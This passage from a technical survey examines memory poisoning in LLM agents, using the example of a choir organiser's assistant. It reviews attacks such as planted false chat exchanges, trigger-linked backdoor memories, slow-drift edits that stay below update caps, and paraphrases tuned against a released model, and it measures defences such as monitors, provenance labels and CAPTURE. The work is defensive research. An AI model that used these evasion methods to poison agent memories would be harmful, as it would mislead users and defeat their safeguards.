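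Here $\phi$ is a fixed embedding model, $q$ and $\tilde q$ are the trained model's internal representations of the next memory in the two cases, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the incoming memories differ by 0.2 and the representations of the next memory differ by 0.3, the ratio is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.25. If both differences are 0.2, the ratio is 1 and there is no penalty.

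So the training penalizes the model for magnifying an error, but not for passing it on at full size. For errors to die out over many cycles, the ratio would have to stay below 1, and the penalty does not push it that low. Choi and colleagues note that a model could also keep the ratio low by ignoring its memory, which would lose true facts along with false ones.

The other three goals concern what the memory contains. Reward Preservation trains the model to predict a label for whether an action completed a subtask. Predictive Preservation trains it to predict what comes next, and Semantic Anchoring aligns its representation with a reference memory. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on tasks not seen in training, in ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments, average score) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks, success rate). The baseline model learned only to imitate recorded examples.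 The last two columns show the same models after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which did not use the extra goals.

| Extra training goal | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, after further training | ALFWorld, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.2 | 92.5% | 42.1 | 92.5% |
| Reward Preservation | 49.0 | 95.5% | 50.5 | 94.8% |
| Predictive Preservation | 44.5 | 91.8% | 46.3 | 92.5% |
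| Semantic Anchoring | 40.9 | 90.3% | 44.6 | 91.0% |
| Update Stability | 48.6 | 94.8% | 49.0 | 94.0% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% | 49.7 | 93.3% |

Update Stability beat the baseline in every column, though Reward Preservation did even better. Update Stability's lead over the baseline in ALFWorld before the further training was three tasks out of 134. With a second model, Qwen3.5 2B, the lead on new ALFWorld tasks disappeared.

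Choi and colleagues say that these scores do not show that false claims persist for a shorter time. The same parameters write the memory and choose the actions, so better actions, rather than better memory, may explain a higher score. They traced false claims through only one episode, from the baseline model, in which one claim persisted despite repeated observations that contradicted it. Testing whether Update Stability makes errors disappear sooner would require planting the same false claims in both models' memories and counting the cycles until they disappear.

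### Slow attacks and sudden changes

An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it by spreading a change over many small steps, as in the slow-drift attacks in the *IEEE Access* study. An attacker has even less need to do this with a summary than with a number, because a single damaging edit may fit within the limit for one update.

A cap also slows correct updates from honest users. If the Corn Hall gets a new owner who cancels every booking, the true value jumps from 0.2 to 1. The uncapped estimate reaches 0.9 after three reports, while the capped one takes 14. These numbers are the same as in the attack because the rule receives the same reports in both cases.

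With text, delaying part of an update can leave the memory inconsistent as well as out of date. Suppose Ines moves the concert to June, which changes the date, the hall, the price, the number of guests and the rehearsal times. A limit of four edits leaves one of these five lines unchanged. If that line is the hall, the assistant starts the next cycle with a June date and a booking at a hall that is free only in May.

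## Can a memory accept real changes and still refuse false ones?

Suppose Ines's assistant stores her home address because suppliers send the choir's sheet music there. In one cycle, she writes that she has moved to Harbour Street. Alternatively, she hasn't moved, but in that cycle the assistant reads a web page that gives Harbour Street as her new address because someone there wants the parcels. The assistant should update the address in the first case and keep the old one in the second, though the new line in its summary could be the same in both.

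A memory that refused every change would keep out the web page's false content, but it would be useless to Ines because it couldn't record real changes. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose protecting a set of core facts and rejecting any update that contradicts them. They acknowledge that this rule might block a real change, such as a user's change of address. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements. The rule would also accept any falsehood that doesn't contradict a core fact, which could include the sentence about the Corn Hall.

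Tests that count only one kind of error can make a bad memory look good. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a memory that stores everything does well on a test of only real changes, while one that never alters a stored fact does well on a test of only attacks. A useful check on updates has to keep both missed changes and accepted attacks rare. It can examine an update's content, its source, or its fit with the user's history.

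### Content: a plausible falsehood looks like a fact

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests a content check in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Before Aegis stores a text, it checks the length and format, searches for passwords and other secrets, and uses rules to detect wording typical of planted instructions. A language model then classifies some texts, including all those from untrusted sources. With the classifier on, this screening caught 83% of the attacks in a benchmark of instructions hidden in tool results.

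For the main test, Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about long chat histories. Another model invented a wrong answer to each question and wrote three short chat exchanges that asserted it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The screening blocked none of the 360 exchanges. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

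Nothing in the wording of "15 playlists" shows that the number is wrong. A filter would need the right number to notice the error, and if the system already had that number, it would not need the memory. The attack was also weak, since the model wrote each text in one attempt without tuning it against Aegis. Karunanidhi tested one system, but the argument applies to any filter that sees only the new text.

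In this test, the correct number was elsewhere in the memory, so checking against stored entries could have revealed a conflict. But Ines's real move also conflicts with her stored address. A conflict means that the two statements can't both be current, but it doesn't show which one to keep.

Content checks also block harmless text. On a set of harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks, two widely used detectors raised false alarms 42.8% of the time. Aegis did so 3.5% of the time with its classifier on. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the lower rate belongs to the version without the classifier, which caught 62%.)

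A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate actions. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had a language model rate stored items for maliciousness from 0 to 100, then varied the score at which the system blocked them. The strictest threshold that still allowed all 27 legitimate actions let 26% of 81 attacks succeed. A threshold that kept the attack success rate below 5% blocked two thirds of the legitimate actions.

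### Source: comparing the summary with what the user typed

The page about Ines's address may read like a message from her, but the software has a record of which one she typed. Even coding agents that merge the conversation into one text for the summariser still store the user's real messages, and Dabirsiaghi built a check that uses them.

After the model writes a summary, ordinary code compares each claim credited to the user with the user's real messages and with the untrusted text in the conversation. If the claim matches the untrusted text more closely by a set margin, the code keeps the claim but marks it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of 324 legitimate claims as unattributed. At that rate, in a summary with 50 things Ines really said, about one would no longer be credited to her.

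A simpler version required each claim to appear word for word in a user message. It caught nearly every false attribution but demoted 72–100% of the legitimate claims, because a good summary paraphrases. By comparison, the protective rule in Gemini CLI's prompt prevented only 13–25% of false attributions in flattened conversations, depending on the model.

The check examines only claims that the summary credits to the user, so "Corn Hall shut in May" would pass if the summary credited it to nobody. The check would also miss a false sentence that Ines had pasted into her own message, because she really sent those words. For the same reason, it would miss requests from the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found.

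### Source: ranking trusted memories first

A system can instead store text from every source and prefer trusted entries when it retrieves them. Aegis does this by adding up several scores, of which two matter here:

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity to the question} + w_t \cdot \text{trust} + \dots$$

The trust score is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted text. Other things being equal, an untrusted entry ranks above a trusted one when its similarity is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$, which is 0.175 with the default weights of $w_t = 0.15$ for trust and $w_s = 0.60$ for similarity. Karunanidhi's planted exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, and the default ranking had no measurable effect on the attack.

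Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raise the margin to 0.544, and with them accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then ran a test with no attack, in which the entries holding the correct answers came from untrusted sources. The same weights pushed all of those entries out of the results, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Ines's assistant could similarly ignore the venue guide's accurate prices along with its false sentence.

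Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well, because one large enough to stop the attacker would also exclude useful outside text. The experiments tested only two settings with the trust score on, so the conclusion rests more on the arithmetic than on measurement. Karunanidhi proposes instead capping the share of results that untrusted entries may fill, but has not yet tested this.

### Source: storing a claim without letting it authorise anything

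Louck's scheme, called TMA-NM, lets doubtful claims into memory but restricts what an agent may do because of them. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent stores something, a separate program called the monitor labels it by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, or an untrusted outside source.
2. The label carries over to anything the agent derives from that item. If the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary still counts as untrusted.
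3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a transfer of data, the monitor checks where the critical detail came from. If the payee or recipient came from untrusted text, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's one-time approval of that exact action.

Under these rules, the assistant could have sheet music sent to Harbour Street if Ines gave the address in her own message. If the address came from a web page, the assistant would have to ask her first, and the monitor would never have to determine whether the page is true.

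Across eight models, direct attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 84% of the time. Attacks that disguised the source, for example by having the agent paraphrase the text or a trusted tool repeat it, succeeded 68% of the time. With the scheme in place, none of the 192 attempts on any of the four routes succeeded. A rival design that traced each memory back to its origin allowed 47% of the disguised attacks, because it treated an item as trusted whenever it could no longer trace the item's origin.

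Louck reports that no legitimate actions with enough trusted support were lost, but every legitimate action that depended on unsupported outside information had to wait for the user's approval. Louck did not measure how often two independent trusted sources exist in real use, so the number of extra approval requests is unknown.

A program also checked the scheme's guarantee in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. It found none in which an untrusted item led to a consequential action without the required support or approval. Louck extends the result to larger memories with a second computer check and an argument by hand, but has not fully mechanised the general proof.

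The guarantee depends on the monitor labeling every channel correctly and on the supporting sources being independent. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. If the labels are correct, the zero attack success rate follows almost directly from the rule, so the benchmark is better evidence that the software implements the rule than that real products could label every channel correctly. The guarantee also covers only actions, so an assistant that had stored the false closure could still recommend the Lido Rooms.

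A correctly labelled user message can also be out of date. Ines might approve a deposit and withdraw her approval ten minutes later. If compaction keeps only the first message, the assistant has a genuine approval that no longer applies. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) therefore proposes basing authorisation on all of the user's messages from the session, in their original order.

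### Why source and timing are not enough

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that uses only an update's channel and the time since the memory last received support for the old belief:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false}) + P(\text{reject} \mid \text{genuine}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much false and genuine updates differ on those two features when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they look identical.

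To see how this works, ignore timing and suppose that 70% of genuine changes arrive in the user's messages and 30% in documents, such as a letter from a landlord. Of the false claims, 20% arrive in text that the user has pasted and 80% in documents. Then

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.7 - 0.2| + |0.3 - 0.8|\big) = 0.5$$

A rule that accepts only the user's messages would accept 20% of the false claims and reject 30% of the genuine ones. The two error rates add up to 50%, and no rule based on the channel alone can get a lower total. If the attacker could get 70% of the false claims into the user's messages, $\delta$ would be zero and the error rates of any such rule would add up to 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

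To do better, a system needs more information, which it can get from the rest of the history or by asking the user. In the example, a rule that never asks is wrong at least 25% of the time if false and genuine updates are equally common. Asking every time would beat it if the chance of a wrong answer plus the burden of asking came to less than 0.25, on a scale where a mistake counts as 1. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of a genuine change, which depends partly on whether the user confirms it.

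### History: does the change fit what the user has done before?

The CAPTURE system uses a small trained model to evaluate each new claim in light of earlier interactions. The model can keep the old belief, add a new one, revise the old one, or narrow it to a particular setting. It can also quarantine the claim, which prevents it from affecting any answer. A quarantined claim expires after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it. If the model is too uncertain to select an option, the system prompts the user for input.

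The system replaces long-standing beliefs only after repeated evidence. Two confident statements from the user are enough if they come in separate sessions, but it takes three within a single session. This protects the memory from a single false sentence. However, if the system treated Ines's address as a long-standing belief, she might have to mention her move more than once.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated conversations that mixed real changes of preference, attacks, and harmless remarks such as jokes. They compared it with a source-only rule that accepted only updates from the user's channel.

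- Planted claims succeeded 11.5% of the time with CAPTURE and 20.0% with the source-only rule.
- The assistant adhered to 83.5% of genuine changes with CAPTURE and 74.1% with the source-only rule.
- The memory falsely admitted 8.9% of harmless remarks as changes with CAPTURE and 19.6% with the source-only rule.

Most of CAPTURE's security gain over the source-only rule came from blocking attacks in text that users had pasted into the conversation. The source-only rule let 43.6% of these attacks succeed, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. For instructions in outside documents, the source-only rule did slightly better (4.8% against 7.0%). Each of CAPTURE's two kinds of check also stopped attacks that the other missed. Removing the trained model that judges each claim raised CAPTURE's attack success rate by 22 percentage points, and removing source labels raised it by 14.

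The ranking changed when Hossain and colleagues let an attacker use the released model weights to choose the most promising of 32 paraphrases. CAPTURE's attack rate more than doubled to 24.7%, while the source-only rule's rose only to 22.1%, the lowest of the four systems tested this way. The 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.29$). On this evidence, CAPTURE is no more secure than the simpler rule against a well-informed attacker, though it follows more genuine changes.

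An attacker can search for wording that misleads a trained model, but can't turn a web page into a user message by rewording it. Attackers without access to the weights were less successful. Against 240 attacks written by 12 outside testers, the rate was 18.3% for CAPTURE and 26.3% for the source-only rule.

Only part of CAPTURE's advantage comes from its special design. A more ordinary model trained on the same labelled examples had an attack rate of 15.9% and followed 82.1% of genuine changes. Language models generated the text of the training and test conversations, so the rates are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting errors in a real product.

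### Gains on one kind of input, losses on another

Zhao and colleagues compared existing memory systems on three categories of input. In outdated inputs, a speaker reports a change that makes a stored fact about them outdated, such as a move to Seoul. Poisoning inputs contain an attack, and standard inputs are everything else.

Evidence-conditioned accuracy counts an answer only if it is correct, the memory manager selected all the records needed to support it, and none of the selected records were outdated or poisoned. The records are checked because a system can answer correctly even when its memory is faulty. For example, A-Mem, the system of linked notes, answered 66% of poisoning inputs correctly, but the selected records contained planted text every time.

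The baseline was a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that managed the memory with a prompt and no special training. Every system they compared with it did worse than this baseline in at least one category:

- Mem0 scored 7.0% on outdated inputs and 2.1% on poisoning inputs, compared with 9.0% and 5.0% for the baseline.
- A-Mem improved on standard and outdated inputs but scored zero on poisoning inputs.
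- A-MemGuard, a defence that discards records inconsistent with the others, raised the poisoning score from 5.0% to 21.3% but lowered the standard score from 40.6% to 33.3%.

The poisoning test had only 47 questions, so Mem0's 2.1% is one correct case and the baseline's 5.0% is between two and three. A-MemGuard's loss on standard inputs is firmer evidence, because that test had 866 questions.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline model on examples built around a single conversation. Some came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as whether people reported a change themselves or someone else did. For a real change, the correct response was to store the new value and mark the old one as valid only until the date of the change. Training raised the scores to 57.3% on standard inputs, 28.5% on outdated ones and 34.0% on poisoning ones.

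That was the best result in every category, but the trained manager still selected planted text for 59.6% of the attacked questions. The same training also lowered the score of another base model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 66% to 28% on a separate benchmark in which newer facts replace older ones without anyone announcing a change.

### Errors in both directions

The table lists the measured errors. The studies used different attacks and counted different things, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable. Figures in brackets are for attackers who adapted to the defence.

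| Test | Check | False content that got through | Genuine content refused or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Content: four-stage screening | 100% of plausible falsehoods | 0.09% of ordinary chat exchanges |
| Maliciousness ratings | Content: strict threshold | 3.7% | 66.7% |
| Maliciousness ratings | Content: lenient threshold | 25.9% | 0% |
| Coding-agent summaries | Source: comparison with user's messages, strict | 18% | 9% |
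| Coding-agent summaries | Source: the same, recommended setting | 23% | 2% |
| Coding-agent summaries | Source: the same, lenient | 44% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | Source: limits on actions | 0% of harmful actions | None with enough trusted support; otherwise all wait for the user |
| Simulated preferences | Source: user's channel only | 20.0% (22.1%) | 25.9% |
| Simulated preferences | History: CAPTURE | 11.5% (24.7%) | 16.5% |
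| Simulated preferences | None: favour recent statements | 51.6% | 14.3% |

When tests varied only how strict a check was, accepting fewer false changes meant refusing more real ones. Because it used more information, CAPTURE made fewer errors of both kinds than the source-only rule, at least against attackers who did not adapt. TMA-NM avoids the trade-off for actions by passing undecided cases to the user.

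How often each situation arises matters as much as the error rates. Suppose Ines makes 50 real changes in a year and meets one planted claim. At the rates in the table, the source-only rule would miss about 13 changes and have a 20% chance of accepting the planted claim. Favouring recent statements would miss about seven changes but have a 52% chance of accepting the claim. If the claim is about which typeface she likes on posters, favouring recent statements is probably better. If it is a permission to pay deposits, accepting it once could do more harm than all the missed changes together.

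Stricter checks therefore make sense where a false memory could do more harm. Louck recommends two independent sources for routine actions that the user can undo, at least three for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's own approval for the most serious actions. A system could apply these rules to money and still accept changes in the user's tastes with much less checking.

A system can also make mistakes about when to ask the user. CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of interactions. About a fifth of its questions were unnecessary, and it failed to ask in 30% of the cases where it should have. If an assistant asks Ines too often, she may also start approving without reading, which would weaken the one check that can settle whether she has moved.

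## Do later clean cycles remove false content?

After a single attack, a falsehood in a memory summary can last for as many cycles as researchers have tested, even if every later cycle brings only honest material. The summariser copies the falsehood from one version to the next, and unrelated honest material does not make it stop. A memory made of numbers often does recover under these conditions, even if no one notices the falsehood.

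### How an error would fade

Suppose each clean update keeps a fraction $r$ of the error it inherits. After $n$ clean cycles, an error that started at $e_0$ has become

$$e_n = r^n e_0$$

The half-life is the number of cycles that halves it, so $r^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$. For $r = 0.8$,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} = \frac{-0.693}{-0.223} \approx 3.1$$

The largest deviation in Ines's invented test results was 60 points. At $r = 0.8$ it would fall to 48, 38 and 31 points over the first three clean cycles, and below 10 points after nine.

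New errors can also enter. If every cycle adds an error $b$, then $e_{t+1} = r e_t + b$, and the error settles where the amount lost equals the amount added:

$$e^* = r e^* + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^* = \frac{b}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and two new points of error per cycle, the steady level is 10 points, however long the clean cycles continue.

| Fraction kept, $r$ | Half-life in cycles | Cycles from 60 points to 10 or less | Steady level if each cycle adds 1 point |
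|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 9 | 5 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 35 | 20 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 179 | 100 points |
| 1 | None | Never | None, the error keeps growing |

The source of $b$ affects what a test can detect. If the summariser makes its own mistakes at the same rate in both arms, those mistakes cancel when we subtract one arm from the other, and the deviation still shrinks by $r$ each cycle. The injected arm can then return to the clean arm while both stay wrong by $b/(1-r)$. If an attacker adds false content to the injected arm every cycle, $b$ doesn't cancel and the deviation never falls below the steady level.

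Choi and colleagues draw on a theorem about recurrent networks that gives the conditions for recovery. The effect of a different starting memory dies away if every update shrinks the differences between two runs and both runs receive the same outside input. The second condition usually fails because the agent's own work changes the input it receives later. If Ines's assistant has written to the Lido Rooms, the wrong hall, the next cycle brings a quote from them. The quote is genuine, but it makes the wrong hall look more like a settled choice.

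### Why a copied claim does not fade

The uncapped estimate of how often a hall cancels had $r = 0.5$, because every honest report moved it halfway to the true figure. All of those reports were about the cancellation rate, which the memory had wrong, but most of the new material a working assistant sees in a day is about something else.

A claim such as "Corn Hall shut in May" also can't shrink by a fifth, because in any one run it is either in the summary or not. We can still use the formula across many runs if $r$ stands for the chance that a claim in the summary is still there one clean cycle later. The share of runs that still contain the claim after $n$ clean cycles is then $r^n$. If the summariser always copies the claim forward, $r = 1$ and every run still contains it after any number of cycles.

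Whether $r$ is below 1 depends partly on what the clean input contains. An email in which the hall's manager offers dates in May gives the summariser evidence against the false claim about the hall's repairs. A request for a poster is also clean input, but it provides no such evidence.

### When the clean input is silent

Dabirsiaghi tested what happens when a model repeatedly summarises its own summary. The experiment used 54 chains, 18 with each of the compaction prompts from pi, Gemini CLI and Codex. Each chain began with a conversation containing planted text and went through five compactions in a row.

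| Prompt | Planted claim present, first summary | Planted claim present, fifth summary | Credited to the user, first summary | Credited to the user, fifth summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 13 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Gemini CLI | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Codex | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 | Not measurable | Not measurable |

Survival was unchanged in all 54 chains. In eight of them the claim had never entered the summary, so only the other 46 test persistence. Those 46 kept the claim through a total of 184 further compactions. If the chance of loss is the same each time, this result is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 1.6% per compaction, or a half-life of at least 42 compactions.

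Later clean cycles didn't restore the claim's source either. With the pi and Codex prompts, no summary in any round noted where the claim came from. With the Gemini CLI prompt, four of 18 summaries did at first and two of 18 did at the end. The judgement on whether the summary credited the claim to the user changed in only two chains. Codex's summaries have no field for attribution, so the scoring could not detect false credit in them.

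The text differed in every round, so the models were rewriting the summaries. But the summaries roughly doubled in length over the five rounds, and Dabirsiaghi describes no new work between rounds, so the summariser never had to choose between the planted claim and newer material. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting alone doesn't clean a summary, but weaker evidence about a busy project, where each cycle brings material that competes for space. The false approval became less prominent in Dabirsiaghi's longer histories, so ordinary work may well weaken a planted claim before removing it.

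In *MemPoison*, Hongtao Wang, Se Yang and colleagues (2026) did add new conversations. (Gao's study of the same title is a different paper.) They planted one false memory in a store of 2,000 genuine entries and tied it to a trigger, a short phrase that brings the memory back when it appears in a later query. They then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue under three kinds of memory maintenance. They measured how often the agent followed the planted memory when a query contained the trigger, and how accurately it answered ordinary questions.

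| Maintenance | Followed the planted memory, after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Ordinary questions answered correctly, after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (merging and summarising entries) | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updating (replacing old entries with newer ones) | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting (dropping less important entries) | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

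Consolidation is the closest of these to a rewritten summary. It lowered the attack's success rate by four percentage points and the user's accuracy by 12. With about 100 test questions, the four-point drop could easily be chance, but the 12-point drop probably isn't. Hongtao Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the summarising model, which merges related details or adds claims that the existing memories don't support.

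They also explain why the planted memory lasted. Updating normally replaces an entry when a similar one arrives, but nothing in the ordinary conversations resembled the planted entry. The forgetting step keeps entries that look important, and an attacker can make a planted entry look that way. Consolidation kept the trigger and the false content together because they formed one coherent statement.

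Every attack query in this test contained the trigger, so the figures measure whether the memory was still present and usable, not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. *MemoryDojo* used ordinary tasks, and in four of its five systems agents acted on planted content less often as mixed sessions passed. Both results are consistent with the planted entry staying in the store while ordinary queries retrieve it less and less often. A memory summary offers less of this protection because the model always reads it in full.

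### When the clean input contradicts the claim

A contradiction helps remove false content only if the summariser detects it and changes the right line. Choi and colleagues traced only one episode, which contained two errors, both made by the model rather than introduced by an attacker.

At one point the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The next observation described the kitchen and an empty pot. When the model updated the memory, it corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

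The two claims then took different paths, although the agent stayed in the kitchen and the pot stayed empty:

- The claim about the pot persisted through several more updates despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. It then became ambiguous and finally disappeared. The memory never recorded that the pot was empty.
- The claim about the location was correct for a while and then became wrong again.

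A single check of the location, just after the correction, would have shown a recovery that didn't last. The loss of the pot claim could also be mistaken for recovery, but it left the agent with no information about the pot. If the line about repairs simply dropped out of Ines's summary, the assistant would no longer treat the Corn Hall as shut, but the summary would still lack the line that gave the hall's price and listed it as first choice.

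Choi and colleagues chose this episode after seeing the results, and it came from one baseline model with three billion parameters. It shows that all of these things can happen, but not how often. A larger model might handle such a plain contradiction better.

They also point out that agreement between successive memories is poor evidence of truth. Each memory is an input to the next, so a claim can recur because the model reused it. A false report of a closure that appears in ten consecutive summaries may come from a single sentence in one venue guide.

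### A store that writes to itself

The most detailed study of self-correction, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler memory. The store began with ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure for a company that doesn't exist. In the main test, nine of the ten records had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight records at random, asked the model a plain question about the fact, and added the model's answer to the store. It never deleted anything. The prompt contained neither the right answer nor a warning about errors.

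No attacker acts after the start, and no outside evidence arrives. The only thing that can correct the store is the model's preference for one version when it reads both. Let $f$ be the false share of $n$ records and $g$ the chance that the next answer is false. The expected change in the false share is then

$$\frac{nf + g}{n+1} - f = \frac{g - f}{n+1}$$

The falsehood's share of the store falls on average if the model repeats it at a rate below that share, and rises if the rate is above it. A model that copied one record at random would have $g = f$, which is the $r = 1$ case, and the expected share would stay the same.

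Chen and colleagues measured $g$ for each number of false records among the eight. In four of the five models, $g$ was below the false share at the start, so the false share should have fallen on average. But over 44 runs per model, most records ended up false in 68% to 82% of runs with those four models, and in every run with the fifth. In a further test with larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

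Few runs ended between mostly true and mostly false. In two runs with the same model, both stores began with nine false records, and seven of the first eight records drawn were false. The store finished 7% false in the run where the model first gave the true answer, and 99% false in the run where it first repeated the falsehood. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome.

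The average change is therefore a poor predictor of any particular run. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the outcomes split so sharply. Starting with eight times as many records hardly narrowed the spread, although they had expected chance to matter less in a larger store. Successive answers evidently don't behave like independent draws. One possible reason is that a model accepts some false figures more readily than others, since the choice of invented fact accounted for most of the variation between runs.

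Several conditions changed the result.

**Starting share of false records.** With one model, a single false record among ten took over in half of the runs. Takeover occurred in 70% of runs when 30% of the records were false at the start, in 75% when 50% were false, and in 68% when 90% were false.

In one test, the software wrote a fixed number of true records at the beginning of each run, evenly throughout it, or at the end. The table gives the share of runs that ended with mostly false content.

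| True records added | At the beginning | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any added true records, the figure was 47% in the same sample of 15 runs and 79% in the later sample of 220. The three schedules for adding 15 records ranked in the same order in a larger test. Simple arithmetic explains most of this order. Adding 15 true records to the original ten lowers the false share from 90% to 36%, but adding them at the end, after the falsehood has filled the store, lowers it only to 90%.

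When the search ranked records by similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random, stores with mostly true records had fewer takeovers and stores with mostly false records had more. With one false record in ten, takeovers fell from 53% to 3%. With nine in ten, they rose from 93% to 100%. The search couldn't distinguish true records from false ones because the question didn't contain the answer. It kept returning the same records, so a chance draw could no longer change the course of a run.

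A rule that stored only answers supported by a majority did no harm when most records were true. When most were false, the rule blocked corrections, and about 99% of the records in each of the five models' stores were false by the end.

A memory summary resembles the ranked search more than the random draw, since the model reads the same text each time. It also tends to have one line on a subject where this store had ten. If that line is false, the summary has no competing version. When all eight records contained the falsehood, models repeated it every time for the invented facts. For the capitals of real places, they repeated it 71% of the time when their knowledge of the capital was weak and 41% when it was strong. A model's own knowledge can therefore correct some errors, but not errors about details absent from its training, such as whether a particular community hall is open in May.

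The store also differs from a summary in that it keeps every true record. With stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time from one random draw of records. For 63% to 75% of the questions, at least one of eight separate draws gave the right answer. Asking again with a new draw can therefore produce the right answer, but it can't help once a rewritten summary has dropped the correct line and the system no longer has access to the source.

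### Ordinary constraints do fade

Summaries can lose content quickly. Zahn and Chana (2026) found this with genuine instructions in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project that mentioned 20 unusual decisions once each, in passing. For example, the client had ruled out a particular database, and the program was to retry a failed operation seven times rather than the usual three. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarised again. The results are averages over five runs.

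| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints still correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 53% |

The remaining constraints were partly preserved. The share still correct fell by about 29% per round from the first compaction to the third, so $r \approx 0.71$ and the half-life was two rounds. The planted claims in Dabirsiaghi's chains had a half-life of at least 42 rounds.

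These losses were also hard to notice, because the model used ordinary defaults, such as three retries, without indicating that anything was missing. Lost facts were easier to detect. After Zahn and Chana had a model compress 2,000 facts about drugs roughly 37-fold, it answered 40% of their questions correctly and replied to the other 60% that it no longer had the information. Such replies reveal a loss only when someone asks about the missing fact, and people seldom ask an assistant to list the rules it is working under.

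Differences between the experiments probably explain part of the gap between planted claims and genuine constraints. Zahn and Chana's summaries had to absorb new work under growing compression, while Dabirsiaghi's could grow. A planted claim might also have faded if it had been one of the 20 constraints.

There are still reasons to expect planted claims to last longer than the constraints did. The constraints were mentioned casually, whereas the planted approval looked like a standing instruction from the user, which compaction prompts ask the model to keep. A false claim can also be copied into the agent's work, as happened with the Lido Rooms on the poster, while a rule the agent obeys often leaves no trace there. For example, a program that avoids a certain database doesn't mention it.

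To measure how much these differences matter, a researcher would need to put a planted claim and a genuine rule with similar wording into the same history and compress both equally. None of these experiments did that.

### When correct content disappears too

A summariser that forgets everything will eventually forget the falsehood, which Choi and colleagues warn against counting as an improvement. To tell forgetting from cleaning, we can compare two survival rates. If a false claim survives each clean cycle with probability $r_F$ and a true one with probability $r_T$, the expected ratio of false to true claims after $n$ cycles is

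$$\frac{F_n}{T_n} = \frac{F_0}{T_0}\left(\frac{r_F}{r_T}\right)^n$$

Clean cycles improve the balance of true to false content only if false claims disappear faster than true ones. If both fade at the rate of Zahn and Chana's constraints, the memory loses content without becoming more accurate. In *MemPoison*, the balance worsened under consolidation. Between the 10th and 40th dialogues, the planted memory kept 96% of its effect, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 87% of its earlier level.

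Comparing summaries with those from a clean arm reveals only some of this damage. Suppose the rule about asking Ines before any payment gradually disappears from both arms at the same rate. The deviation between them would be zero, which would count as full recovery, even though the assistant in either arm might now pay a deposit without asking. A test therefore also has to check both summaries against what Ines originally wrote.

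## When does an explicit correction repair the summary?

An explicit correction can repair a memory summary if it supplies the right answer, or if the model still has the evidence to work it out. The correction points to the error, whereas in an ordinary clean cycle the summariser has to detect by itself that new material conflicts with an old line. But if Ines writes only that the cost of the concert looks wrong, her assistant can identify the line to check but may have no evidence to check it against.

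### A total without its items

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), a separate study from *Manufactured Confidence*, gives the example of a customer who buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The correct total is $28 + 18 = 46$ dollars. A false note lists the pens subtotal as $27, so the model calculates a total of $55. In a later session, the user says that the pens subtotal is wrong but doesn't give the correct figure.

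| What the summary contains | What the model can work out |
|---|---|
| The total was $55 | Nothing |
| The total was $55, with pens at $27 | The notebooks cost $55 - 27 = 28$ dollars, but the price of the pens is still unknown |
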